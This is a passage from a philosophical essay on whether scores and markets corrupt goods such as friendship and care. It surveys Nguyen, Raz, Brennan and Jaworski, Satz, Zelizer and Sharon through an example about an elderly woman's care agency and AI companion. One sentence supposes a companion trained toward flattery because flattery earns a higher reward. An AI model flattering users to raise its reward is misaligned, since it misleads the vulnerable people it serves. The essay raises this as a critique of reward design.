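*Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score*, explains why people so rarely question metrics. Metrics look objective, so people don't notice that someone made a choice, and they look clear, so there seems to be nothing left to investigate. In 1948, for example, a cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service valued a day's visit at 12.5 cents. The calculations that followed were careful, but they relied on somebody's decision about what natural beauty is worth. Nguyen calls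 this objectivity laundering, by analogy with money laundering. People can make the same mistake with a reward model, because its exact mathematics depends on someone's decision to use raters' preferences as a measure of comfort.

Another form of laundering replaces a complicated quality with a simpler one. Professional wine tasters score wine without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with steak. High scores sell wine, so many winemakers have turned to big, fruity wines that score well in tastings but add little to a meal. The scoring has changed the good itself, as critics of markets say prices do. But winemakers responded to the scores because they affect sales, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of measuring.

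### Friendship on a scale

If Raz's argument about money and companionship is sound, it gives a reason to object to some comparisons even when they harm nobody. The argument starts from his claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that being a friend partly consists in refusing to trade the friend for money and being indignant at the suggestion. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the argument with an example in which an eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars to end a friendship with Eve.

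Raz concludes from the refusal that friends believe friendship and money are incommensurable. The refusal expresses high regard for the friendship, so it must rest on some belief about friendship and money. That belief can't be that friendship is worth less than money, or exactly as much. Raz thinks it can't be that friendship is worth more either, because then people should be happy to buy friends, and they aren't.

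Raz accepts some choices that mean losing a friendship. People move away for better-paid jobs, and nobody is indignant. He explains that a job is part of a whole pattern of life in which work and companionship legitimately compete, whereas taking cash for not seeing someone is a direct exchange.

In a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Raz locates the symbolic significance in "the very judgment that companionship is incommensurable with money". If the judgement is what matters, a score could offend against it even if no one trades on the score. Whether it does depends on what else is on the same scale. The diary in which Edith's daughter scores days with her mother compares those days only with one another, so it is consistent with everything Raz says. An index of wellbeing that adds points for companionship to points for income makes the comparison that he thinks friends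 must reject.

Even so, Raz's argument wouldn't justify banning the index. The belief is a condition of being someone's friend, so the requirement doesn't apply to a statistics office. Raz also says that people who rank money above friendship make no mistake and do no wrong.

Chang doubts that friends need to believe friendship and money are incomparable. Someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar is surely still a friend. And if you had never considered whether the two are comparable, your first answer could hardly settle whether your past friendships were real. Money would also be just as incomparable with friendship as friendship is with money, so it is hard to see how believing this honours friendship in particular.

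Chang proposes instead that a close friendship can be "emphatically" better than a sum of money, meaning that it would remain better however much money someone added. A distant, slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher might not be. This explains the refusal just as well, and it allows friendship and money to be compared. It still rules out a simple weighted sum, in which a large enough payment outweighs any friendship. A scale on which money counted only up to a ceiling could avoid that result. If Chang is right, the objection is again to a particular kind of scale.

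### Plural values and a fixed target

There is a more general reason to doubt that one number can represent everything people value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Raz's example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. No single score can reproduce these judgements, because if neither career scores higher, they score the same, and then any improvement to one puts it ahead.

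Philosophers disagree about what the example shows. Some think "better" is vague here, as "bald" is. Chang thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, an exact score is misleadingly precise. Others think one career may be better, or the two may be equal, even though we can't tell which. In that case, a correct score might exist.

Researchers who try to align AI systems with human values seldom address the question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that most never defined values and relied on people's preferences instead. At first they didn't plan to check whether each paper defined values, because they assumed that papers on value alignment would. They searched for papers that cited four influential ones, including landmark studies of training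 on human preferences, so the sample probably leans towards that method.

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of human values, whether a reward or a list of written principles, is enough to keep AI systems aligned as they become more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three problems. Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to value. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. And using an AI system can change what the words in its specification mean. For instance, an assistant trained to get users' consent might become so trusted that they approve things they would once have refused, and their approval would still count as "consent" under its designers' definition.

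The usual technical reply to the second problem is to keep the values separate and have the system find every option that no other option beats on all counts. Spizzirri answers that the system must eventually choose one of these options. To do that, it has to weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which isn't practical at scale.

Choosing arbitrarily may not be as bad as Spizzirri suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Amartya Sen a theory of rational choice on which a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. On that theory, if law and music are incommensurable, either choice is justified. But a series of such choices can leave someone worse off, even if each one looks permissible. Someone might give up the musical career for a legal one, and later give that up for a musical career slightly worse than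 the first. A system that made many such choices would need to take its earlier ones into account.

Spizzirri objects to what the paper calls closure, when a specification of values stops changing in response to what it governs, but doesn't conclude that people should stop specifying values. Retraining every month isn't enough, in Spizzirri's view, because the target stays fixed between rounds and the concepts behind it may never change. Spizzirri wants systems that can revise the concepts too, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable and that such systems might drift away from human values.

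The paper accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor from outside, so its objection depends on how autonomous a system is. One of its main examples of conflicting values is content moderation, so the argument gives love and care no special protection.

### Whether any domain is off limits

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) does set certain goods apart. Drawing on anthropology, it questions three assumptions: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and turn them into numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a suitable thing to optimize.

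Schmer-Galunder cites Marcel Mauss's work on gifts against the first. A gift creates an obligation to give something back, but only after a delay, because an immediate return would turn it into a transaction. A dataset could record the delay without recording why it matters. Schmer-Galunder answers the second with Norman Campbell's view that we can truly measure only quantities that can be added together, which excludes beauty, justice and love. That standard seems too strict because it would also exclude temperature, which we measure well even though combining two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't produce water at 80.

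The objection to the third assumption is stronger. As Aristotle saw, courage isn't taking as much risk as possible. Engineers could reward a moderate amount instead, but the right amount depends on the person and the danger, and a fixed target wouldn't account for either.

Schmer-Galunder accepts optimization in logistics, resource allocation and route planning, but argues that in relationships, care and the search for meaning it "actively undermines what it claims to serve", because their value depends on people not optimizing for them. A friendship that someone pursues for its social usefulness is no longer a friendship. This is the closest counterpart to Sandel's claim that you can't buy a friend, and it is convincing as a claim about the friends' own motives.

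The argument doesn't extend easily to people outside a friendship. A council might plan its bus routes to maximize the number of old people who can visit their friends, without harming Edith's friendships. The argument is stronger against a companion trained to make Edith feel befriended, because there optimizing replaces the concern a friend should have for her. This objection is narrower than a rule against optimizing anything to do with relationships.

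Nguyen's account doesn't provide a wider rule, because value capture can happen with measures of steps, law schools or wine, and anyone who keeps a measure under control avoids it. According to *The Score*, large-scale measurement works best for qualities that stay the same across contexts, that people can count mechanically, and that involve no value decision. Antibiotics meet these criteria well, since they clear bacteria from most human bodies in much the same way. Health meets them poorly, because a sprinter and a casual climber want different things from their knees. Edith's comfort would meet all three poorly. But Nguyen accepts that rough measures of health are useful for whole populations, and warns only against treating them as complete or as decisive for individuals. Failure to meet the criteria is a reason to be cautious about a number, but far from enough reason to forbid it.

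Nguyen comes closest to listing domains when proposing "value federalism", by analogy with leaving some laws to states and cities. On this view, whole societies should share precise targets for carbon emissions and vaccination, while individuals and small groups should work out their own values in fitness, music and family life. Even this proposal limits only how widely people share a target, and leaves them free to measure. Nguyen would not object to a family scoring its Sunday dinners and dropping the scale when it stopped being useful, but would object to a single score for every family in the country, even if each had agreed to it. Edith's agency, which uses the same row of faces for all its clients, falls between these two cases.

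## The case that no good is off limits in principle

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think it is a mistake to look for goods that money shouldn't buy. In Cato Unbound's *If You May Do It for Free* (2015), a summary of their book, they defend the rule that whatever you may do for free, you may also do for money. They agree that nobody may sell a slave or hire a murderer. But the payment isn't what makes these acts wrong, because it is also wrong to give someone a slave as a present or to kill a stranger as a favour to a friend.

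Brennan and Jaworski accept what they call incidental limits on what people may sell. In *If You Can Reply for Money, You Can Reply for Free* (2017), they give the example of a guitar that you have promised to give away. Selling it would break the promise, but that doesn't show that guitars are unfit for sale. An inherent limit would have to come from the kind of thing being sold and apply however people sold it. They think there are no inherent limits, except on things that nobody may have in the first place.

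To refute Brennan and Jaworski, a critic must find something that people may give away but not sell, and then show that no redesign of the market would remove the objection. They think critics usually fail at the second step. Anderson criticizes surrogacy brokers for bad business ethics and surrogacy contracts for leaving women heartbroken, so Brennan and Jaworski suggest getting rid of the brokers and changing the contracts. Anderson also complains that the trade exploits surrogates' generosity, because women who sympathize with childless couples ask for less money. Brennan and Jaworski reply that professors who care about their students also accept lower salaries, and nobody concludes that universities shouldn't pay professors.

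This test is very demanding because a critic has to rule out every possible market. Legislators choose only among the markets that a real government could run. If every kidney market that a country could police would exploit poor people, the country might have good reason to ban kidney sales even though the thesis would still be true.

In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Barber* (2015), Brennan uses two invented characters to make a related distinction between what is immoral to sell and what the law should restrict. One thinks that all buying and selling is immoral, even buying and selling political theory books, but that nobody has the right to stop it. The other thinks that you may sell anything you may give away, but only in heavily regulated markets under strong democratic control. Both views are coherent, so lawmakers can't decide what to permit just from the thesis that you may sell anything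 you may give away.

### The meaning of money

Suppose someone designs a kidney market that exploits and harms nobody. A critic might still object to what the sales express. Brennan and Jaworski call this a semiotic objection, and *Markets without Symbolic Limits* distinguishes three forms. Selling a good might show that the seller regards it as merely useful. It might send a disrespectful message whatever the seller thinks. Or it might make a close relationship impersonal, as when someone leaves a partner a tip on the pillow.

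They answer that people decide what money means, and decide differently in different places. Among the Merina of Madagascar, it would be disrespectful for a husband not to give his wife money after sex. According to the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, Americans in the late 1800s didn't consider money a thoughtless present.

Conventions can also do harm. Brennan and Jaworski imagine that, through some bizarre law of physics, a baby dies whenever anyone says "Some things have a dignity, not a price!" People would have to stop saying it, however respectful the sentiment. They think kidneys are a real case. When they wrote in 2015, about 100,000 Americans were waiting for a transplant, and most would not get one. If a market would save many of these patients and had no other serious fault, the belief that it degrades the body would be causing deaths, and Americans should revise the belief instead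 of forbidding the market. Where a culture won't change, they think individuals may sell anyway. One sympathetic reviewer of *Markets without Limits* goes further, suggesting that people with the influence to change a harmful convention may have a duty to try.

The argument depends on the market having no other serious fault, and much of the dispute about kidney sales is over whether it has one. The argument also does not always favour markets. *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended* (Rondel, 2021) points out that the same test could require a society to start disapproving of sales it now accepts.

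Rondel also questions the Merina example. The Merina attach a different meaning to paying for sex, but perhaps what they call respectful sex is not the good that Westerners mean by the phrase. If selling a good changes it, a market's benefits and drawbacks are hard to compare, because the market no longer supplies the thing that people wanted more of. This is a weak objection to selling kidneys, which work equally well whether or not anyone paid for them, but a stronger objection to selling honours.

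Rondel invents a thesis called "Lotteries Without Limits" to show how little follows from the claim that markets have no essential meaning. Lotteries have no essential meaning either, so by the same reasoning it would never be wrong to distribute something by random draw, even sexual partners. The example is badly chosen, because people's right to refuse a partner explains what is wrong with the draw. A lottery for the Nobel Prize in Physics would be a better example. It need not violate anyone's rights, but the winner would get a medal and some money without the honour. Changing people's attitudes to lotteries wouldn't help, because the prize recognizes achievement and a random draw doesn't select for it. This supports Rondel's main recommendation, to ask what a good is for before asking whether to sell it.

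### What a purchase reveals

In *Can't Buy Me Love*, Sparks argues that part of a sale's meaning doesn't depend on custom, because it comes from the buyer's preferences. Someone who buys one thing and passes over a similar one shows a preference between them. People give love, admiration and approval in response to particular reasons. You can admire someone for being brave, or even for being generous with money, but you can't admire them in exchange for £50. Someone who paid you to admire them would be buying an imitation. If they kept buying it and never tried to earn the real thing, they would seem to undervalue the real thing.

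As an example, Brennan and Jaworski sold acknowledgements in their own book. Sparks would have wanted to be thanked for helping with the argument, and nobody can buy that kind of thanks.

A purchase reveals such a preference only if the buyer had a realistic alternative. A widower who pays for company because all his friends have died isn't ranking paid company above friendship. Sparks concedes much of this and focuses on societies instead of individual buyers. Someone who buys followers on social media may just need the exposure. But the trade makes it harder for people to show real admiration online, and Sparks thinks a society that allows it may be expressing the wrong attitude to admiration. Sparks considers votes the clearest case, since a voter who sells a vote can no longer use it to show approval.

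Brennan and Jaworski's answer, *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money* (2018), argues that people can buy these things without having defective preferences, and that Sparks hasn't shown that acting on a defective preference is wrong. It also argues that Sparks has misunderstood their thesis and so hasn't produced a counterexample, and that it is unclear whether the ways people give love freely are any better. Sparks's own account supports the point about counterexamples, at least for admiration, because if nobody can sell real admiration, nobody can do wrong by selling it. The point about defective preferences is less convincing when applied to a whole society, which may have reason to discourage a trade that damages something valuable even if no single buyer does wrong.

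But that reason is about damage, and it would apply whatever the trade expressed. In *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, Jonker (2019) uses a distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice to show that this is a general problem for semiotic objections. Smoke on the horizon can mean fire, because fire causes smoke. It can also mean war, if people have agreed to use it as a signal. In Jonker's terms, the smoke indicates a fire but expresses a call to war, and people can revise only what it expresses. So if a sale expresses something objectionable, Brennan and Jaworski can tell us to change the convention, and if it indicates something objectionable, such as contempt for the seller, the real objection is to the contempt.

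Jonker doesn't conclude that the markets are acceptable. Satz objects that prostitution represents women as men's sexual servants. Jonker replies that, if so, it matters much more that prostitution often makes women into servants. Satz's objection is stronger when it is based on this harm rather than on symbolism.

Jonker's distinction also helps with Edith's satisfaction score. Asking her to grade a morning she spent crying may seem insulting, but people could come to see the row of faces as a sign that the agency cares what she thinks. If the agency introduced the faces because its managers had stopped reading the carers' notes, the unread notes would be the real problem, and removing the faces would not solve it.

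Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that symbols are conventional and matter less than a market's benefits, but tries to rescue the objection by arguing that some sales involve a wrong stance towards the good, whatever they symbolize. Brennan replied on a blog that he and Jaworski couldn't tell how this differed from the versions they had already rejected. It does seem different, because a stance is an attitude and not a message. But Layman would still have to show that sellers take that stance, and a grieving daughter who sells her father's piano may love it as much as ever.

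### Single sales and systems of sale

Rondel's most useful objection is that "market" can mean either a single exchange, as at a garage sale, or a set of laws and institutions that makes buying and selling the normal way to distribute something. Brennan and Jaworski ask critics to name a thing that people may give away but not sell, which sounds like a question about single exchanges, but the kidney market they recommend is of the second kind.

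Satz discusses how the *Titanic* rationed lifeboat places by class of ticket, and suggests that the law might forbid ships to carry passengers with unequal access to lifeboats. The philosopher David Schmidtz imagines a captain who has to turn away a desperate passenger as a volcano engulfs the dock, because the law no longer allows more passengers than lifeboat places. In that case selling an unsafe ticket would be right, but as Rondel says, it doesn't follow that shipping lines should sell such tickets routinely.

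Rondel doesn't say when sales add up to a system, except that a large number isn't enough and that social and legal institutions must be involved. Brennan and Jaworski could respond that a system is just another way of selling, and that people can redesign it. But then they and their critics would be arguing about which systems to build, and the rule about doing things for free or for money wouldn't help them decide.

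The philosopher James Stacey Taylor thinks the critics were arguing about something else. *Satz and Semiotics* (2020) argues that Brennan and Jaworski attribute to Satz a semiotic objection that Satz never made, and that they misunderstand Satz's project as a whole. *Markets with Limits* extends the charge to their reading of other critics. It blames the errors on academics who follow market norms instead of academic ones, so the book is also an argument that some work suffers when people run it like a market.

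David Dick makes a similar point in *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets*. He thinks Brennan and Jaworski's argument overlooks critics' usual objection, which is that a market's message causes or involves some further wrong, such as harm.

The charge looks right about Satz, whose main concern is power, but less clearly right about Sandel. *Markets without Symbolic Limits* quotes Sandel's remark that a market in children "would express and promote the wrong way of valuing them", even if the buyers treated the children well. "Express" fits Brennan and Jaworski's reading, but "promote" is a prediction about how the market would affect people's attitudes. The second edition of their book, *Markets without Limits*, adds evidence that semiotic objections are widespread. Even if these objections are common, defeating them doesn't answer the predictions about harm.

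### A parallel thesis for measurement

Brennan and Jaworski's thesis is about selling. A parallel thesis about measurement, which they don't put forward, would be that if you may judge something informally, you may also score it. For example, if Edith's daughter is allowed to think that her mother had a bad day, she is also allowed to write "4" in her diary.

The constructed thesis can answer some obvious objections in the same way as the original. Grading people's worth by their race is wrong, but so is judging it that way without numbers. A guest who holds up a card marked "3" after a wedding speech is rude, but could have written the same number in a diary without being rude, so the fault lies in displaying the score. Scores also mean different things in different settings. Most people don't find it degrading when judges mark figure skaters on artistry or nurses ask patients to rate their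 pain out of ten.

Raz's argument about friendship doesn't refute the parallel thesis either. Someone who privately thinks a friendship with Eve is worth about £40,000 has already made the comparison that Raz says friends must refuse, and writing the figure down doesn't make the comparison worse.

The best support for the thesis is the information people miss when they refuse to measure. Suppose Edith's agency compares the lengths of its visits and finds that clients without relatives nearby get only 19 of their 30 minutes. No carer would have noticed this, because each carer sees only a few clients. Measurement can also reveal unpaid work. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper, even if she goes on doing the same work. Edith's daughter may spend twenty hours a week looking after her mother without any of it appearing in the national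 accounts. A survey of how people spend their time would include those hours, and a government could then consider what would happen if people like her stopped.

Another argument is that numbers protect people from arbitrary officials. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often turn to strict calculation when outsiders don't trust their judgement. The United States Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its methods of cost-benefit analysis while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. Victorian actuaries, who had more standing, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace their expert judgement.

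Edith could benefit from such a formula. If a council official decides at their own discretion who gets home care, families who are good at complaining may get more of it. If the council publishes a points scale, Edith's daughter can check the sum and appeal. But Porter explains why calculation spread and doesn't claim it always improves decisions. A points scale also restrains a kind official who can see that Edith needs more help than her points entitle her to, and it gives power to whoever wrote the scale. And if an AI system grades Edith's needs in a way that nobody can explain, her daughter loses the protection of being able to check the calculation.

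Finally, an unmeasured good may lose out to measured ones. Valuing a day's visit to a national park at 12.5 cents was crude, but leaving visits out of the calculation would have valued them at nothing. Similarly, if a law barred the supplier of Edith's voice companion from scoring comfort but still allowed it to train the companion on minutes of use, the companion might learn to keep her talking whether or not it comforted her.

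These arguments are stronger for measurements that are easy to check, such as minutes, hours and points on a published scale, than for measurements of comfort. The benefits of recording the length of Edith's visits therefore don't show that anyone should score their warmth. But the parallel thesis is only that turning a permissible judgement into a number isn't wrong in itself, whether or not the number is useful. That seems true for a private diary.

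### From a private tally to a score for everyone

The parallel thesis becomes less plausible when many people use the same score. Suppose a landlord thinks a tenant is unreliable and writes "3 out of 10" in a notebook. The next landlord may form a better opinion. If the first landlord instead enters the score in a database that every landlord in the country consults, it can hurt the tenant's rental applications in any city. Each landlord is only doing what the thesis allows, but the tenant has lost the protection of landlords making up their own minds.

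Scores, like sales, don't create a system on their own. A million people could score their mothers' days in private diaries without affecting anyone else. The scores become a system when a common rule makes them comparable and people with power over others act on them. Hodgson (2020), in *On the limits of markets*, objects that Brennan and Jaworski play down the possibility that moving from a gift to a sale raises its own moral issues. Moving from a private opinion to a shared score also raises its own moral issues, because the score can reach strangers and outlast the circumstances that led to it.

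Consent weakens the parallel further. Brennan and Jaworski start by presuming in favour of voluntary trades that benefit both sides, but the tenant may never have agreed to the score and may gain nothing from it. Informal judgements don't need consent either, since people are free to think what they like about each other. That freedom reasonably covers a private notebook, but it doesn't obviously cover a database used to decide where someone can live.

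A defender can again answer that the fault lies in the design. The database could delete old scores, let tenants appeal and ignore grades from landlords with a grudge. These changes would help a great deal. But landlords can compare scores from different places only if everyone applies much the same rule, and as Nguyen argues, such a rule leaves out context that a person on the spot would consider. Redesign can reduce this loss of context but can't eliminate it as long as the scores have to be comparable.

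A shared tenant score leaves out context, but a common rule may still be better than relying on prejudiced landlords. Shared restaurant scores leave out context too, so the problem doesn't depend on housing being a special kind of good. But a bad tenant score may leave someone with nowhere to live, which is worse than a restaurant owner losing customers.

Training an AI usually creates a system in Rondel's sense, because the supplier applies one reward to a companion that many people will use. The parallel thesis doesn't cover this step, since permission to score comfort doesn't include permission to maximize the score. A change of convention can't make a reward harmless either. If the reward is 6 for flattery and 5.5 for a franker reply, training will favour flattery for all the companion's users, even if they come to regard a comfort score as respectful, as the Merina regard money after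 sex.

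## The case for limits based on power and vulnerability

Like Brennan and Jaworski, Debra Satz doubts that the meaning of a good usually determines whether people may sell it. But she would restrict some markets and close others because of how they affect the people involved.

In her reply to Sandel in Boston Review, Satz argues that how people value most goods has little to do with whether they trade them, so the idea that selling a good corrupts it gives lawmakers little guidance outside a few cases such as friendship. Someone can regard food as a basic human need and still be happy for shops to sell spaghetti, and a paid childminder can be fond of the children. Satz thinks a liberal society gives people "the right to be crude" even when a sale expresses a poor way of valuing something, as buying a wedding toast might.

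Satz suspects that inequality explains many of the reactions that Sandel attributes to corruption. Her example is a chain of kidney swaps that linked 60 people. Many people who accept such chains oppose kidney markets. She says the important difference is that nobody in a chain can use money to get a kidney, so rich and poor patients have equal standing.

Sandel's explanation also fits people's approval of kidney chains, since someone who objects to selling body parts can still accept swaps. Suppose a public agency were the only buyer of kidneys and gave them to the patients who needed them most, so that rich patients had no advantage. If people who approve of kidney chains still objected, their approval of the chains wouldn't show whether they were worried that only the poor would sell, as Satz would expect, or objected to selling body parts at all, as Sandel would.

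A leaked memo is better evidence for Satz's view. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she discusses the memo, in which Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, proposed that more of the world's polluting industries should move to poor countries. He reasoned that illness costs less in lost earnings where wages are low. The memo caused an outcry, but critics could object to it without agreeing about what pollution means, and could consistently accept a market in pollution permits between American companies. Satz thinks they had other reasons to object. Poor countries might agree to take toxic waste only because they were poor, and corrupt governments might agree without considering the citizens who would live beside it.

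### Four signs of a noxious market

In the chapter *Noxious Markets*, Satz sets out four criteria for identifying objectionable markets. Two concern the condition of the people affected. People have weak agency if they lack important information, or if others trade on their behalf, as parents do when they send a child to work. They are vulnerable if they need something so badly, or can get it from so few suppliers, that they would accept almost any terms.

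The other two criteria concern a market's results. A market can do extreme harm to individuals by leaving them destitute or without a say in matters that affect their basic interests. It can also harm people's equal standing, which for Satz means they can make claims on one another without having to beg or push others around.

A market can be noxious without meeting all four conditions. Many people object to diamonds that pay for civil wars, whatever the diamonds mean to their buyers, because the wars kill thousands and most of the victims had no part in the trade.

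Consent doesn't always remove the problem. Satz imagines a version of the *Titanic* on which every passenger could afford a place in a lifeboat and understood the danger, but some chose a cheaper ticket without one. If the ship sank, the passengers in the boats would have to decide whether to push the others away, and could demand almost anything in return for a seat. And once such tickets were on sale, employers could require their staff to use them. Child labour has similar effects on other people's choices. One poor family may be better off if a child works, but when many families do the same, adult wages fall and parents can no longer afford to keep their children at home.

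Satz recommends matching the remedy to the problem. Better information can help people with weak agency, and extra income or a public alternative can help those who are vulnerable. She would forbid some trades, such as the sale of votes. But in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (2023), she warns that a ban may drive a trade underground, as bans on selling kidneys have done.

### Selling under protective rules

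Radin also looks for something between a free market and a ban. She describes a double bind, in which letting desperate people sell something personal may degrade them, but forbidding the sale leaves them just as desperate and without the money. Her answer is incomplete commodification, which lets people buy and sell some contested things only under careful regulation. In her 1987 article she applied this to paid sex, which she would make legal to sell but not to broker or advertise.

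Radin wants such rules to symbolize the value these things have outside the market and to reduce the inequality behind the sales. The second aim is easier to defend, because a minimum wage and sick pay help Edith's carer whether or not anyone sees them as a sign that care is special. Anyone defending a purely symbolic rule would have to answer Brennan and Jaworski's objection that people can change what a sale means.

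A similar compromise is possible for scores. A rule could allow Edith's agency to collect satisfaction ratings to find neglected clients, but forbid it to publish the ratings or base carers' pay on them.

### How people mix money and intimacy

Zelizer uses the phrase "hostile worlds" for the belief that love and economic calculation belong in separate spheres and contaminate each other when they meet. In *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005), she argues that people mix the two all the time. Parents pay childminders and give their children pocket money, migrants send wages home, and friends lend each other money.

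People manage this by matching the kind of payment to the relationship. An American guide for psychotherapists recommends charging money at normal rates, because barter and special discounts can complicate treatment. When people who are close quarrel about money, they often argue about whether it was a wage, an allowance or a present, as well as the amount. Zelizer calls the effort of sorting this out "relational work".

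She rejects the hostile worlds picture, in which money turns close relationships into impersonal exploitation, because close studies find that people usually fit payments into their wider obligations without destroying the relationship. Shared money can even be evidence of love. After Patricia McAneney died in the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, a federal fund compensated her brother. Margaret Cruz, who had lived with McAneney for almost twenty years, sued him for a share. To show that they had been a couple, Cruz cited their mortgage payments, joint credit cards and life insurance policies naming each other. A New York judge refused to dismiss the claim.

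In a review of Sandel's book, The Hedgehog Review (2012) credits Zelizer with having "disposed of the sociological cliché that money debases social relations". That goes too far. Zelizer shows that money and intimacy can coexist, but she also reports that people ban some combinations as improper. The guide for therapists, for example, warns against accepting substantial gifts from patients. Sandel could say he is defending such bans. Zelizer would answer that people use them to prevent confusion between similar relationships, and that they don't show money contaminates everything.

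Her evidence doesn't transfer easily to scores. People can match a payment to a relationship only if they have some control over the payment, and neither Edith nor her carer chose the row of faces. Scores can also reveal more than payments. Zelizer defines intimate relationships as those that depend on knowledge or attention not widely available to outsiders. The agency can pay the carer without learning that Edith cried about her sister, but it couldn't score Edith's mood without learning something about it.

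### Technology companies in health care

The philosopher Tamar Sharon argues that a line between market and non-market activities misses much of what technology companies do. In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (2021), Sharon finds that these companies typically justify moving into health care by appealing to values other than profit or the freedom to buy. An Apple executive described putting a heart monitor in the company's watch as "democratizing" information and empowering customers. Verily, a life sciences company with the same owner as Google, emphasized its ability to manage large amounts of health data efficiently. As Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook said that the company made no money from ResearchKit, its software for running medical studies on iPhones, and had built it for the good of society.

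Sharon doesn't take the statements at face value, but observes that doctors and medical researchers make similar arguments, and that such aims can influence what companies build. A company that sincerely wanted to empower patients could still do damage. Even if nobody made a profit, medicine that valued patients' independence above everything else might neglect people who need someone to watch over them, and medicine that put health first in the same way might accept constant monitoring and the loss of privacy.

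A later paper, *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024), adds a digital sphere to those Walzer described. Companies can fairly earn an advantage in this sphere by making good digital products. The advantage becomes illegitimate when it gives them power over medicine or education, where they may lack expertise and don't answer to the public as public bodies do. They also bring the values of digital technology, such as efficiency, standardization and control, which can displace the values of the sector they enter. Privacy rules don't prevent this. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple gained a role in managing public health by designing privacy-friendly contact-tracing software.

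Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology may cut across every sphere instead of forming its own, and they defend the idea of a separate digital sphere mainly as a useful way to notice risks. A more serious problem is that they rely on Walzer's view that the shared meaning of a good determines how it should be distributed. Satz calls that view "pretty much hopeless" as a general basis for limiting markets, because people disagree about what goods such as health care mean. The complaint about unaccountable power doesn't depend on Walzer's view, but the complaint about displaced values requires some account of which values belong in medicine, so it faces the same disagreements as Sandel's argument.

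Digital tools don't always displace an institution's values. Rannisto and Lehtiniemi (2026), in *AI Redefining Societies*, describe software that predicts risk in social work on the assumption that people with similar pasts will have similar futures, whereas social workers talk to clients and treat them as able to change. But in Finnish prisons, where some inmates volunteer for data work, the authorities have fitted the work to their own aims of rehabilitation and keeping prison life close to life outside. These brief case studies of very different technologies suggest, but don't prove, that an institution can keep its own values if it controls how it uses a tool.

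### Questions to ask about an AI score

Satz wrote her criteria for markets, but each has a counterpart for scores.

| Criterion | Question about a score |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Can people refuse the score without losing something they need? |
| Weak agency | Can they see it, and find out how it works and who uses it? |
| Harm to individuals | Can they contest it before it costs them their care, job or home? |
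| Harm to equal standing | Who gains when it rises, and does it give some people power over others? |

Edith's satisfaction score could do badly on these questions, partly because it exposes both her and her carer. If the agency bases pay on the score, the carer can't easily refuse to be rated and may have no chance to explain a bad score. Edith may feel she has to give 5 out of 5 to someone who will help her wash the next morning. The agency gains from a high average even if its clients are only being polite. The rating would be much less objectionable if Edith could skip it, the carer could respond to it, and the agency used it only to find unhappy clients.

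The voice companion raises a harder problem. Suppose it estimates from Edith's voice how comforted she feels, and the supplier trains it to raise that estimate. Edith may not know the estimate exists, and the supplier gains if comforted clients keep subscribing. Even if a law required the supplier to show Edith her estimates and let her withhold them from training, she would still be talking to a companion shaped by other people's data. As with child labour, one person's refusal achieves little once the practice is widespread. Users would need some collective say over what the companion is rewarded for in training, perhaps through a body that represents them.

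It might also help if the people who choose the reward had to live with the results. Satz suspects that officials find it easier to cut spending on public schools when their own children go elsewhere. Similarly, the supplier's directors might choose the reward more carefully if their own parents used the companion.

People can use these questions without agreeing on what care is for. They still have to make judgements about fairness, which Sandel thinks are as disputed as judgements about corruption. He adds in Boston Review that the moral harm of letting people pay to jump a queue depends on whether they are waiting for a concert, a doctor or a vote. Similarly, a low score matters less when it keeps someone from booking a restaurant than when it keeps them from getting home care. Satz can explain the difference by appealing to people's basic interests. That commits her to a view about which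 goods people need to live as equals, but not to a full account of what each good means.

### A fair score for a friendship

Suppose Edith and her oldest friend, Joan, agree to let an app score the warmth of their weekly phone calls. Both can see and correct the scores, either can switch the app off, and nobody else sees the results or profits from them. Satz's criteria give no reason to object to this arrangement.

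A corruption theorist can reply that the score may still damage the friendship. Joan might put off telling Edith about a worrying diagnosis because sad calls score badly, or ring on Sundays mainly to keep the average up. Both women might enjoy watching the numbers rise and never notice that their friendship had suffered.

Satz could accept much of this, since she agrees that love and friendship are hard to buy and sell. But it would be a reason for Edith and Joan to delete the app, not for a government to ban it. If people have a right to be crude, they presumably have a right to score their phone calls. Sandel wouldn't necessarily want a ban either, but the public argument he calls for could influence which apps companies build and people use.

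The two views differ less if millions of friends use the app. *Noxious Markets* includes weakened concern for others in its list of harms to society. If widespread scoring made people less willing to have difficult conversations with their friends, Satz would have a reason to restrict it. When only Edith and Joan use the app, she has no such reason, and the corruption argument identifies a loss that her criteria leave out.

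## Experiments on whether counting changes what is counted

It is partly a question of fact whether an app that scores Edith and Joan's weekly calls would spoil the calls for them, and the positions suggest different answers. If Nguyen is right about value capture, a count can displace people's reasons for doing something even when nobody pays them. Someone who agrees with Brennan and Jaworski would expect the effect to depend on custom and design, so a better app or new habits could remove it. Experiments can show whether counting alone changes what people do and how much they enjoy it.

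### Shapes, steps and pages

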